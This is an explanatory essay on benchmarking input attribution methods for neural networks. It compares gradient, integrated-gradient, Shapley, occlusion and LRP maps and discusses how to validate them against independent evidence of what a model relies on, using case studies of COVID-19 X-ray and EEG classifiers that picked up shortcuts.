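# Benchmarking input attribution methods: can attribution maps be validated against evidence of what a model uses?

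## What attribution maps claim, and why they need a benchmark

A machine learning model such as a neural network turns an input (an image, a sentence, a row of a table) into an output, such as a score for "cancer". It does this using many learned numbers, and people can seldom work out from those numbers why an input produced its output. Input attribution methods are one way to address this problem. They score each feature of a single input (a pixel, a word, a table column) by how much it mattered to the model's output. The scores for one input make up an attribution map, also known as a saliency map. For images, people usually draw it as a heatmap over the picture.

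People mainly use these maps to check what a model has learned. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, describe a network that learns to detect cancer from X-ray images. The images come from a general hospital and a specialised cancer centre, and the cancer centre puts a small timestamp in the top-left corner of its images. Since the cancer centre sees far more cancer, the network can do well by detecting the timestamp. The timestamp is then a shortcut, meaning that it predicts the label (the correct answer for each image) in the training data for reasons unrelated to the task, and may fail elsewhere. Developers who already suspected the timestamp could run the network on the same images with and without it and compare the outputs. But nobody can list every possible shortcut in advance, so people look through attribution maps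 for anything odd, which works only if the maps are right.

### Five families of methods

A model takes an input $x$ with features $x_1, \dots, x_d$ and produces an output $f(x)$. For a classifier, $f(x)$ is the score of one class. An attribution map is a list of $d$ numbers $A_1, \dots, A_d$, one for each feature. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (Taimeskhanov and Garreau, 2025) defines an attribution method as any mapping from an input and a model to such a list. This definition is broad enough to include a rule that gives every pixel a score of 1, so what a map means depends entirely on the formula used to compute it.

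Many formulas also need an "empty" reference input $x'$ for comparison. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, justify this by the way people assign blame, which involves comparing what happened with what would have happened without the cause. For image recognition, they suggest a black image.

The simplest family uses the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when one feature changes slightly and the others stay put. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, scored pixels by its size:

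$$A_i = \left|\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

A large score marks a pixel where a small change would move the class score a lot. A common variant, gradient times input, keeps the gradient's sign and multiplies by the feature's value, so that $A_i = x_i \, \partial f / \partial x_i$. The multiplication changes what is measured, from the output's sensitivity to a feature to the feature's contribution to the output. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) uses two investments to show how both measures can be correct yet rank features differently. Suppose that capital after ten years is $1.05x_1 + 10x_2$, and that an investor puts 100,000 dollars into the first investment and 1,000 into the second. The gradients are 1.05 and 10, so the next dollar should go into the second. Gradient times input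 gives 105,000 and 10,000, so most of the final capital came from the first.

Gradients describe only the immediate neighbourhood of the input, and this can mislead. Sundararajan and colleagues give the function $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$, which climbs from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and is flat from there on. At $x = 2$ the gradient is 0, although $x$ is the only thing that could have raised the output. Their remedy, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along the straight line from the reference input to the actual one:

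$$A_i = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i} \, d\alpha$$

The scores then add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, the full difference between the two outputs.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built the attribution method SHAP on them. Imagine that the features join the input one at a time in random order. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the output at the moment it joins:

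$$A_i = \frac{1}{d!} \sum_{r} \bigl( f(S_r \text{ with } i) - f(S_r) \bigr)$$

The sum runs over all $d!$ orders $r$ in which the $d$ features can join, and $S_r$ is the group of features that join before feature $i$. Most models cannot run on an incomplete input, so we must define $f(S)$ for a group $S$ that lacks some of the features. Lundberg and Lee use the model's expected output given the features in $S$. The alternative is to fill in the missing features from a reference, regardless of the values of the known ones. The two choices yield different Shapley values when features are correlated, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) points out. The number of groups doubles with every extra feature, so for inputs as large as images, practical methods only approximate the Shapley values.

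Occlusion is the most literal approach: cover something and see what happens. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), Zeiler and Fergus covered portions of an image and recorded how the classifier's output changed. For a feature or group of features $G$,

$$A_G = f(x) - f(x \setminus G)$$

where $x \setminus G$ is the input with a grey patch, a zero or some other filler in place of $G$. The method needs no access to the inside of the model, but the result depends on how much one covers at a time. When Ancona and colleagues tried patches of different sizes on the same image, only the bigger patches produced a map that centred on the main subject.

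Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) works backwards through the network. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, treat the output $f(x)$ as a quantity of "relevance" and pass it down layer by layer so that the total never changes. In their basic rule, a unit $i$ receives relevance from each unit $k$ above it in proportion to what it contributed to $k$:

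$$R_i = \sum_k \frac{z_i w_{ik}}{\sum_h z_h w_{hk}} R_k$$

where $z_i$ is the activation of unit $i$ and $w_{ik}$ is the weight of its connection to $k$. The relevance that arrives at the input layer is the map. Keeping the total constant does not by itself make a map meaningful. Bach and colleagues construct a rule for a linear classifier that conserves relevance perfectly and yet gives every feature the same sign as the output, so that nothing in the image could ever count as evidence against the prediction.

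Grad-CAM (Selvaraju et al., 2016) scores regions of an image by summing the activation maps of one network layer, each weighted by the average gradient of the class score with respect to that map.

### One function, two different maps

Two features are enough to make these methods disagree. Take

$$f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + x_2 - x_1 x_2$$

at the input (1, 1), with (0, 0) as the reference. On inputs of 0 and 1 this is the logical OR: the output is 1 if at least one feature is present. The table works out the score of $x_1$, and $x_2$ gets the same score by symmetry.

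| Method | Calculation for $x_1$ | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | $1 - x_2$ at (1, 1) | 0 |
| Gradient times input | $1 \times 0$ | 0 |
| Occlusion | $f(1,1) - f(0,1) = 1 - 1$ | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | $(1 - 0) \times \int_0^1 (1 - \alpha)\, d\alpha$ | 0.5 |
| Shapley value | average of $f(1,0) - f(0,0) = 1$ and $f(1,1) - f(0,1) = 0$ | 0.5 |

The gradient and occlusion give neither feature any importance, while integrated gradients and Shapley values attribute half of the output to each. All four calculations are correct, but they measure different things. The gradient measures the effect of a tiny change to one feature, which is zero at (1, 1). Occlusion measures the effect of removing one feature while the other stays, which is also zero because the remaining feature is enough to keep the output at 1. Integrated gradients divide up the rise in output from 0 to 1 as both features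 increase together from the reference. Shapley values divide up the same rise as the features are switched on one after the other.

Sarpong and Commey also work through the product $x_1 x_2$, the logical AND. Integrated gradients and Shapley values again give 0.5 and 0.5, although both features are now necessary, whereas either was enough for OR. Occlusion does distinguish the two functions. It gives 0 and 0 for OR, even though the output depends on the input, and 1 and 1 for AND. This makes it suitable for finding out whether deleting a single feature would change the decision. It is a poor choice for dividing up credit, because its scores add up to 0 for OR and 2 for AND, when the output is 1 in both cases.

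Integrated gradients and Shapley values can also disagree with each other. Sundararajan and colleagues show this with $\min(x_1, x_2)$, the smaller of two numbers. At (1, 3) with reference (0, 0), integrated gradients give all the credit to $x_1$, while Shapley values split it equally. They call a preference for one result over the other "somewhat subjective". The choice of reference also affects the result. Moving it from (0, 0) to (1, 0) changes the integrated gradients of the product from 0.5 and 0.5 to 0 and 1. LRP is missing from the table because its result depends on how a network's layers compute $f$, so two networks with identical outputs can receive different maps.

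Sarpong and Commey trace such disagreements to choices inside each method, including the reference, the path and what it means for a feature to be absent, and they want studies to report these choices alongside the maps. This is sound advice, but reporting the choices is not enough. Nobody can read a real network's function to see what each score means, as anyone can with a function of two variables, so even a fully documented map may give a wrong idea of what the network is doing.

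### A wrong model or a wrong map

If the map for the X-ray network highlights the timestamp, the network may rely on the timestamp, or it may correctly use the tissue and the attribution method may be wrong. The map looks the same in both cases. A map that highlights the tumour is no easier to interpret, because the network may rely on the timestamp while the method highlights the tumour for an unrelated reason, such as its sharp outline.

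| | Network relies on the tumour | Network relies on the timestamp |
|---|---|---|
| Map highlights the tumour | Justified reassurance | False reassurance: a bad model passes |
| Map highlights the timestamp | False alarm: a good model fails | Justified alarm |

A person looking at the map can see what it highlights (the row) but not what the model uses (the column). The two errors also have different consequences. A false alarm wastes a good model, while false reassurance puts a bad model into a clinic with a map that seems to show that it is sound.

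Sundararajan and colleagues could not think of an experiment for evaluating attribution methods that would separate faults in the model, faults in the attribution method and side effects of altering the data. For example, if changing the highest-scoring pixels lowers the network's output, the map may be right, or the output may have fallen because the altered image is unlike those the network was trained on. They turned instead to axioms, formal properties that a good method should have.

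Inspecting attribution maps more closely does not help validate them. Ancona and colleagues warn that people judging by eye favour maps that match their expectations over methods that may reflect the network more closely. Zhou and colleagues cite SmoothGrad, a variant of the gradient method that counts as an improvement because its maps are less noisy and easier to read, though it is not clear why a correct map should be smooth.

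### Three meanings of "important"

Some of the confusion comes from the word "important", which can mean three different things about a feature. The model may rely on the feature, so that changing it changes the output. The feature may be informative, meaning that it is statistically associated with the correct label in the data, whether or not any model uses it. It may also be justified, meaning that a model ought to use it for the task under a stated causal, scientific or legal standard. The X-ray timestamp is informative, but no medical standard would justify using it. Some networks may rely on it, but Zhou and colleagues note that a network trained on the same images could use only genuine medical features.

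A model can also rely on a feature that, on its own, carries no information about the label. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example in which a measurement $x_1$ equals the label $y$ minus some noise $x_2$ that is unrelated to $y$. The best model computes $x_1 + x_2$, which recovers $y$ exactly. If $y$ is 1 and $x_2$ is 3, then $x_1$ is −2 and the model outputs 1. Replacing $x_2$ with 0 changes the output to −2, so the model needs $x_2$ to recover $y$. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable. In a medical version, blood pressure is related to a disease and age is not, but normal blood pressure depends on age, so a good model uses age to correct the reading.

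Haufe and colleagues criticize gradient methods, integrated gradients, Shapley values and LRP for giving scores to suppressors, because users take a high score to mean that the feature is associated with the label. This is a convincing account of how people misread maps, but whether scoring suppressors is a flaw in the methods depends on what the map is meant to show. A map meant to show what the model relies on would be wrong if it left out the suppressor $x_2$. Haufe and colleagues also doubt that "using a feature" has a clear meaning here, because a change to $x_2$ in the world would also change $x_1$ and leave the output unchanged. The phrase does have a clear meaning if it means that the output changes when we give the model a different value for $x_2$ and keep the other inputs fixed.

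*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) makes the corresponding distinction for ground truth, meaning what a map should show. Ground truth can concern either the process that generated the data and its labels or the model's behaviour, including any reliance on accidental correlations. The paper tests against the second kind.

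People need different things from attribution maps. In the examples of Haufe and colleagues, a developer who wants to drop unused columns needs to know only what the model relies on. A physician wants to be sure that a clinical model does not depend on features without biological relevance, and a regulator wants to know whether sex or race unduly affects hiring decisions. A non-zero score for sex is not enough for the regulator, because the model may treat sex as a predictor of job performance or may use it to remove an irrelevant difference from another feature. At best, the map shows that the model relies on sex. The regulator also needs evidence about the data and a standard for what counts as undue influence.

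### Faithfulness and plausibility

Faithfulness is how well a map matches what the model relies on, and plausibility is how well it matches what people expect to matter. A map can score high on either measure and low on the other, because a radiologist can be right about where the tumour is without knowing which parts of the image the network used.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, urged researchers to distinguish faithfulness from plausibility. They define a faithful explanation as one that accurately represents the model's reasoning process, which a map with one number per feature could hardly do. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AttributionLab*, ask that the features a map picks out match those that influence the output, which is closer to what a map can achieve.

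An attribution map is most dangerous when it is plausible but unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's actual reasoning. If the explanation is merely convincing, the judge can't tell that it is unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore argue that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement of explanations, since anyone who understood the model well enough to judge an explanation would not need it. Human annotations of the "right" features do not solve the problem, because they describe what the model should do, and a faithful map of a mistaken prediction should differ from them.

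They also argue against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. An explanation is an approximation and loses information, so it will always depart from the model on some inputs, and finding one such input proves little. It is more useful to measure how faithful a method is, for which models and on which inputs.

### What a benchmark needs

A benchmark for faithfulness needs a model whose important features are known without using an attribution method. Yang and Kim (2019) note in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* that nobody knows which features are important to ordinary models. Researchers can get around this by setting a network's weights by hand, or by planting in the training data a feature that the network has to learn. But as Zhang and colleagues point out, a network trained on designed data may not use all of the designed features, and it may use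 others.

Next comes a score. Zhou and colleagues use the share of total attribution that falls on the correct features $C$:

$$\text{Attr\%}(C) = \frac{\sum_{i \in C} |A_i|}{\sum_{i=1}^{d} |A_i|}$$

If the model relies only on those features, a faithful map should come close to 100%. Some methods mark features without grading them, so they could catch every correct feature by marking the entire input. For these methods, Zhou and colleagues report both precision (the share of marked features that are correct) and recall (the share of correct features that are marked).

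Attribution scores need to be compared with simple baselines. If the correct region covers 40% of an image, a map of random numbers will put about 40% of its attribution there, so a method that reaches 45% is barely better than random. An edge detector, a filter that marks where brightness changes sharply, is a harder baseline to beat. Objects have edges, so its output often looks like a sensible explanation. *XAI-TRIS* (2023), a set of synthetic image tests, found that simple edge filters could outperform attribution methods on a task where the position of the object of interest varies. An edge filter's score depends only on the images, because the filter doesn't use the model. If an attribution method can't beat that score, its own score is no evidence that it tracks the model.

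## What would show that a model uses justified features

A hospital that says its cancer classifier "looks at the right things" is claiming both that the model relies on some feature F, such as the shape of a mass in the X-ray, and that F is justified for this task. Each claim needs its own evidence. If an experiment proves that a network relies on a timestamp, the timestamp may still be an unacceptable basis for diagnosis. A medical textbook can establish that the shape of a mass matters in cancer, but not that any particular network uses it.

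Attribution maps can only address which features a model relies on, so the standard for whether those features are justified has to come from elsewhere. When the hospital claims that a network uses justified features, it usually also means that the network uses only those features. A network can rely on both the mass and the timestamp, so evidence that it uses the mass doesn't rule out the timestamp.

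### Four standards that can disagree

Under a causal standard, a feature is justified if it has a causal link to the target. In diagnosis the link usually runs from the disease to the feature, as when pneumonia clouds the lung on an X-ray. Statisticians call a correlation spurious when it has no such link and arises from chance or a common cause. In *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, Bell and Wang (2024) found that very few of the 65 machine learning papers they analysed relied on a causal definition. Researchers instead objected to a correlation because it was irrelevant to the task, would fail on new data, differed from what a human would use, or was harmful. Causal definitions are rare partly because testing for causation requires intervening in the world, which a fixed training set does not allow.

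A stability standard is weaker, requiring only that the association between F and the target hold wherever people will use the model. Bell and Wang give an example that meets this standard but not the causal one. The phase of the moon affects both the tides and the brightness of the night, so a model might predict tides fairly well from brightness even though brightness does not affect them.

Under an expert standard, a feature is justified if specialists use it. This standard is easy to apply, but it excludes any feature specialists have not yet discovered. A legal standard requires that the law allow the decision to depend on F, and a law can forbid a feature even if it is causal, stable and familiar to every expert. Other legal requirements do not specify which features a model may use. For example, the passage of the European AI Act that Haufe and colleagues quote requires high-risk systems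 to "enable deployers to interpret the system's output and use it appropriately".

The standards often agree, as they do for a pneumonia classifier that Bell and Wang discuss. The classifier detected a metal token that technicians place on patients before an X-ray. Hospitals position the token slightly differently, so its position predicted how common pneumonia was at each hospital. The token has nothing to do with the lungs, its position will have a different meaning at another hospital, no physician would diagnose from it, and the resulting errors could harm patients.

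A patient's age is a harder case. Diagnostic Imaging's *Shortcuts are bad even for AI* quotes Alex DeGrave, who studied COVID-19 classifiers, on a system that judges from an X-ray that someone is elderly and infers COVID-19 because the disease is more common in older patients. DeGrave calls this shortcut "not wrong per se". It is stable wherever older patients are more often infected. Whether it meets the causal standard is unclear, since age may affect who falls ill, but the disease does not cause the signs of age in the skeleton. It fails the expert standard, because physicians expect an X-ray finding to reflect patterns of disease in the image. Experts also have a practical reason to object, because a doctor who already knows the patient's age and treats the classifier's output as separate evidence about the lungs will count age twice. Whether the shortcut is legal depends on the decision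 and the jurisdiction.

None of these standards is correct for every purpose. Anyone who calls a feature justified should name the standard they are using, because a feature can meet one standard and fail another.

### Why accuracy does not identify the features

Developers normally test a model on held-out data, which comes from the same source as the training data but is not used in training. High accuracy on this data shows that the model uses something informative, but not what that is.

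Suppose that every cancer image in a training set shows both a mass and a timestamp, and that no other image shows either. Write $m$ and $t$ for their presence (1) or absence (0), and consider the models

$$f(m, t) = a\,m + (1 - a)\,t, \qquad 0 \le a \le 1$$

These models all output 1 for every cancer image and 0 for every other image in the data, so they have perfect accuracy on held-out images from the same source. On a healthy patient's image with a timestamp, the output is $1 - a$, which ranges from 0 for the model that relies only on the mass to 1 for the model that relies only on the timestamp. All values of $a$ fit the data equally well, so the value a trained network ends up with depends on arbitrary details of training, such as its random initial weights.

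D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models that do equally well on held-out data. In one of their examples, models predict pressure inside the eye from a person's genes. People tend to inherit certain genetic variants together, so researchers group these variants into clusters and give the model one representative of each. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 predictors with different representatives. The predictors performed about equally well on British test data, but their performance varied far more on data from people outside the British group. A predictor's performance on one population was only weakly related to its performance on the other (a rank correlation of 0.135, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation).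 This example is unusually good evidence that equally accurate models can rely on different features, because a predictor can't use a variant it never receives, and so no attribution method is needed to establish the difference.

The same problem arises when the models have identical inputs. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in their random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training. All of them scored close to 75.9% on held-out images, but those scores did not show how each would behave on unusual images. Across their experiments, training procedures that differed only in the seed could produce models with different shortcuts.

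*Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025) reports that earlier work had established that different types of classifier reach similar accuracy on a large cancer dataset but rank substantially different genes at the top. The paper warns against averaging such rankings before checking whether the models cluster around one explanation. If half the models rely on one group of genes and half on another, the average ranking won't accurately describe any of them.

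Gene rankings are weaker evidence than the eye-pressure experiment, because two rankings can differ even when the models agree, if the ranking method is unreliable. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) measures disagreement between equally accurate models by how much the top features in their attribution maps overlap. It cautions that low overlap does not prove that the models work differently.

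Underspecification is also relevant to the legal standard. According to *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026), equally accurate models are common in noisy tasks such as predicting who will reoffend, and some methods search among them for a less discriminatory one. If a search finds one, nobody can defend the more discriminatory model as necessary for accuracy.

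Sometimes a shortcut predicts the label better than the justified features do. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin cancer classifier that relied heavily on the ink marks doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. A doctor may know things about the patient that the photograph doesn't show, so the most accurate model for those photographs has to use the ink. Retraining with a new seed could fix an unlucky case of underspecification, but here every accurate model would have the same fault, so the remedy is different data.

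Evidence that a model relies on a feature applies only to the trained model that was tested. If a hospital retrains its network, even on the same images, it has to test the new network.

### Evidence that a model relies on a feature

Researchers have used six kinds of evidence to establish reliance. They differ in what they entitle someone to conclude.

| Evidence | What it licenses | How it can mislead |
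|---|---|---|
| High accuracy on held-out data | The model uses something informative | Shortcuts in the training data recur in the test data |
| Lower accuracy on data where a shortcut no longer works | The model probably relied on that shortcut | Something else may have changed as well, and other shortcuts may still work |
| A changed output after an edit to F alone | The output depends on F, for these inputs | The edit may leave traces, or another feature may stand in for F |
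| High accuracy after training on data where only F carries the information | The model must rely on F | The result does not extend to models trained on ordinary data |
| An architecture or internal mechanism that cannot compute F | The model does not rely on F | F may reach the model through other inputs, and being able to use F is not the same as using it |
| Agreement with domain knowledge | The explanation is plausible | The model may reach the expert's answer by another route |

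Edits come closest to the definition of reliance, since they change the feature and observe the output. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, turn this into a score for shortcuts that point to one class $j$. They take inputs that do not contain the shortcut and that the model does not assign to $j$, add the shortcut, and count how often the prediction switches to $j$:

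$$\text{score}(F, j) = P\bigl(\hat{y}(x \text{ with } F) = j \;\big|\; \hat{y}(x) \neq j\bigr)$$

Here $\hat{y}$ is the class the model predicts. A model counts as reliant if the score exceeds 0.85 and as normal if it stays below 0.1 for every class and every shortcut tested. Models between the thresholds fall into neither group, which keeps the experiment clean but leaves out the partial reliance that ordinary models may well have.

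Adding a timestamp to a healthy patient's image tests whether the timestamp is enough to change the network's prediction, while removing it from a cancer patient's image tests whether it is necessary for the prediction. If either the mass or the timestamp is enough for the network to predict cancer, removing the timestamp from an image with both won't change the prediction, just as occluding one input of a logical OR doesn't change the output when both are true. Someone who ran only the removal test would wrongly conclude that the network doesn't use the timestamp.

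An edit must also change F and nothing else. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues point out that removing something from natural data usually means filling the gap with an estimate, which can introduce artefacts or make the input out-of-distribution, meaning unlike anything in the training data. It helps to make equally large edits elsewhere in the image and check whether they change the output as much.

Stress tests on whole datasets avoid artificial edits but are less precise. They can compare accuracy between groups within a test set, such as images with and without a timestamp, or measure it on new data from another hospital. Data from another hospital can differ in many ways, so a drop in accuracy rarely shows which feature is responsible.

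The strongest guarantee that a model uses a feature F comes from training it on data where only F carries information about the label. Researchers can plant F and scramble the labels so that no model can be accurate without using F. This guarantee applies only to models trained for this purpose, so it doesn't cover a model that a hospital already uses.

Agreement with domain knowledge is the weakest of the six because, as Zhou and colleagues note, it supports only a map's plausibility. Disagreement is no better a test, because a good model may use suppressor variables, which according to Haufe and colleagues often do not match what an expert expects.

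### COVID-19 classifiers that recognised the source of the X-ray

Early in the pandemic, several groups reported networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021) investigated what such networks learn. The published networks were trained on positive and negative images from different places. DeGrave and colleagues reproduced this weakness in their Dataset I, which combined 112,120 negative images from a single US hospital with 408 positive ones from journal figures and websites. Anything that distinguished the two sources also predicted the label. Their Dataset II seemed safer because its 96,270 negative and 1,596 positive images came from the same region of Spain, though from different sets of hospitals and different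 periods.

They trained networks on each dataset and tested them on both. Their measure was the AUC, the probability that a random positive image gets a higher score than a random negative one, so that 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. DeGrave and colleagues report these averages:

| Training data | AUC on new images from the same dataset | AUC on the other dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset I | 0.992 | 0.76 |
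| Dataset II | 0.995 | 0.70 |

The networks lost about half of their advantage over guessing in one direction and about 60% in the other, losses that their held-out accuracy did not indicate.

The drop alone does not prove that the networks relied on shortcuts, and DeGrave and colleagues tested other explanations. Simpler models showed the same drop, so it was not limited to large networks, which might be especially prone to learning incidental patterns in the data. The task might also have changed, because images from journal figures probably show visible signs of COVID-19, while the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, which can be positive when the lungs look normal. But the drop persisted when the researchers counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of the disease.

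To find the shortcuts, they used an attribution method that extends integrated gradients by averaging over many reference inputs. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs. They also highlighted the edges of the image, arrows, laterality markers (letters that show the patient's left or right side), and the shoulders, which tended to sit at the upper border in positive images and slightly lower in negative ones.

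DeGrave and colleagues then tested these leads by editing images. When they swapped the laterality markers between a negative and a positive image, the negative image's log odds of COVID-19 rose from −13.86 to −0.01, which takes the predicted probability from about one in a million to just under 50%. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, and the paper's p-value implies that only four of these raised the score more. The positive image's log odds fell from 10.00 to 4.37, further than after any random swap, but its predicted probability was still almost 99%. The marker therefore had a large influence on the network's output but did not determine the diagnosis alone. Moving the shoulders of a negative image to the top corners also raised its score more than nearly all random patches did. These results are direct evidence that the network relied on the edited features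 in these images, and they would be valid even if the maps that prompted the edits had come from a poor method.

The study also shows why testing at another hospital is not enough. Networks trained to recognise a patient's sex, or whether the X-ray was taken from the front or the back, kept an AUC of at least 0.949 on the other dataset. If either is related to COVID-19 in both places, a classifier can use it as a shortcut and pass the external test. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of their networks' performance came from real signs of disease. This is a reasonable inference from the size of the drop and the shortcuts that also work on the other dataset, but no experiment in the study isolates the contribution of the lungs.

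A later project, *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, looked for shortcuts in the data rather than in a classifier. It uses "detectives", networks that each detect one candidate shortcut. If a detective can tell positive from negative images, the dataset contains that shortcut. The detectives found differences in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, an early public dataset assembled by computer scientists, but found neither in three datasets curated by medical professionals. Such a test can warn developers before they train a classifier, but it shows only that a feature is informative. They need a separate test to show whether a given model relies on that feature.

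DeGrave and colleagues audited hundreds of networks. In Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, DeGrave said that research groups had published instructions instead of trained models, and that randomness in training means the same instructions can produce "a whole range of models", which is an example of underspecification.

### Brain signals that gave away the instruction

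A recent study combines several kinds of evidence about brain-computer interfaces, which translate electrical activity recorded from the scalp (EEG) into commands. In a common design, a person imagines moving the left or right hand, and a classifier predicts which from the EEG. During training, an arrow tells the person which hand to imagine. The arrow itself causes a brief brain response, which can differ between left and right arrows. A classifier could therefore learn to detect which arrow the person saw, and it would then be useless for steering a wheelchair, where there is no arrow to follow.

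Trocellier, Kojima and colleagues (2026), in *Visual cues in MI-BCI induce biases in EEG classification models*, tested this on two public datasets, with 85 and 54 participants. They trained each model twice, once on the signal from the moment the arrow appeared and once on a window of the same length that started half a second later, when they expected the response to the arrow to be over. They compared two deep learning models, the convolutional network DeepConvNet and the large pretrained model REVE, with CSP+LDA, an older method that summarises each recording by its average power. The figures are the percentage points of accuracy that the models gained when the window included the arrow's appearance, in tests on people whose data was not used in training.

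| Model | Dataset with 85 people | Dataset with 54 people |
|---|---|---|
| DeepConvNet | +12.6 | +5.4 |
| REVE | +8.9 | +5.3 |
| CSP+LDA | −3.2 | −3.3 |

The deep models with the arrow in view were better by the usual criterion, and their attribution maps suggested why. In the larger dataset, importance was concentrated in the first half second and at electrodes towards the back of the head. When the window started later, importance spread across the whole trial, and DeepConvNet's maps centred on two electrodes over the areas that control hand movement. Three attribution methods gave similar maps, but their agreement adds little evidence because all three use gradients or closely related quantities and could share a fault.

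Trocellier and colleagues also looked for evidence outside the maps by averaging the raw signals around the arrow's appearance, without a classifier. In the larger dataset, the visual responses to left and right arrows differed clearly at about 0.2 seconds, close to the peak of DeepConvNet's maps at 0.19 seconds. They then divided participants by how much the early window changed DeepConvNet's accuracy. The responses to the two arrows differed more in the participants for whom accuracy had changed most, which is what one would expect if the network relied on the response to the arrow.

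The design of CSP+LDA supports the same conclusion. It averages power over the whole window, so it cannot pick out a brief response at a particular moment. Trocellier and colleagues also filtered its input to remove the slow waves in which such responses mostly appear. This explains why CSP+LDA gained nothing from the arrow, but the comparison therefore changes both the model and the filtering. The architecture's limits were also not absolute, since CSP+LDA picked up signals from the back of the head for a few people when they trained it on one person at a time.

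Trocellier and colleagues tried to remove the visual response by dropping the three electrodes most likely to pick it up and retraining DeepConvNet, but this failed. Accuracy was still 84.3% with the arrow's appearance and 75.1% without it. They attribute this to electrical activity spreading through the head, which lets other electrodes pick up the same response. Deleting the inputs that a map highlights does not remove a feature that other inputs also carry.

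The evidence makes it very likely that the network trained with the arrow relies on it, but does not prove it. The two windows produced different networks, and people began imagining the movement as soon as the arrow appeared, so the first half second may contain some of the intended signal. A more direct test would be to replace the first half second of a left-hand trial with that of a right-hand trial and run the same network on the result. If the prediction switched, the network would depend on that half second, but attributing the effect to the arrow would still require the raw signals.

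Whether the arrow is a justified feature depends on the application. Trocellier and colleagues stress that the response to it is real brain activity and might be useful in other devices. For a wheelchair, the feature fails the stability standard. In stroke rehabilitation, the arrow may stay on the screen, so the classifier could remain accurate. But the therapy is meant to reward activity in the motor areas, and this classifier would reward paying attention to an arrow, so the feature would be wrong for this purpose even though it is stable.

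### If reliance is already known, why make a map?

Attribution maps are meant to reveal shortcuts that developers don't already suspect. This limits one objection to validating maps against independent evidence, which is that a map adds nothing if the evidence has already shown what a model relies on, and nobody can check the map if there is no such evidence. The objection has some force for suspected shortcuts, because developers can test those with edited images.

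The reply is that researchers can use known cases to calibrate a method for unknown ones. Doctors evaluate a blood test on patients with known biopsy results, then use it on patients who haven't had a biopsy. Similarly, researchers can run an attribution method on models when they already know which features those models use, record how often the method is right, and use that record to interpret its maps of other models.

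The comparison with medicine also shows what else one needs to know. Suppose a method raises an alarm for a fraction $s$ of models that rely on a shortcut and for a fraction $u$ of models that do not. If a fraction $p$ of all models rely on a shortcut, the probability that an alarm is correct is

$$P(\text{relies} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{s\,p}{s\,p + u\,(1 - p)}$$

If $s = 0.9$ and $u = 0.2$, 82% of alarms are correct in a benchmark where half the models rely on a shortcut. In a hospital's collection where only 5% of models do, the same method's alarms are correct just 19% of the time. A method can therefore score well on a benchmark and still give mostly false alarms in practice. The absence of an alarm would be more informative in the hospital, since fewer than 1% of the models without one would rely on a shortcut.

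All of this assumes that $s$ and $u$ stay the same outside the benchmark, which is doubtful when the new models or shortcuts differ from those in it. It also assumes that the evidence used for calibration was correct. If researchers wrongly believe that their benchmark models use a planted feature, they will penalise the methods that correctly ignore it.

Using maps to find problems also assumes that someone will look at a map and notice that something is wrong. Blood tests mostly avoid this assumption because a laboratory can compare a value with a fixed threshold. Work by Adebayo and colleagues suggests that this is a serious weakness of maps. They trained networks on X-rays and dog photographs with planted shortcuts, which were a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. When the researchers knew what to look for and used images that contained the shortcut, attribution methods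 could pick out the tag and the stripes but did less well with the blur. To imitate someone who does not know the shortcut, the researchers used images without it and compared maps from networks that relied on the shortcut with maps from normal networks. If the two maps look alike, that person has no reason for concern. By this measure, none of the methods could conclusively detect the problem. Some maps also highlighted the shortcut in networks that did not rely on it.

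This is a demanding test, because a faithful map cannot highlight a tag that is not in the image, though an auditor with thousands of images might find some that do contain it. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a different way to measure whether explanations separate models that rely on a shortcut from normal ones, and concludes more favourably that some methods may be effective for unknown shortcuts. The disagreement does not undermine the calibration argument, but it narrows what a benchmark must test. A method that highlights a tag the researchers planted and looked for may not reveal a shortcut to someone who doesn't already know about it.

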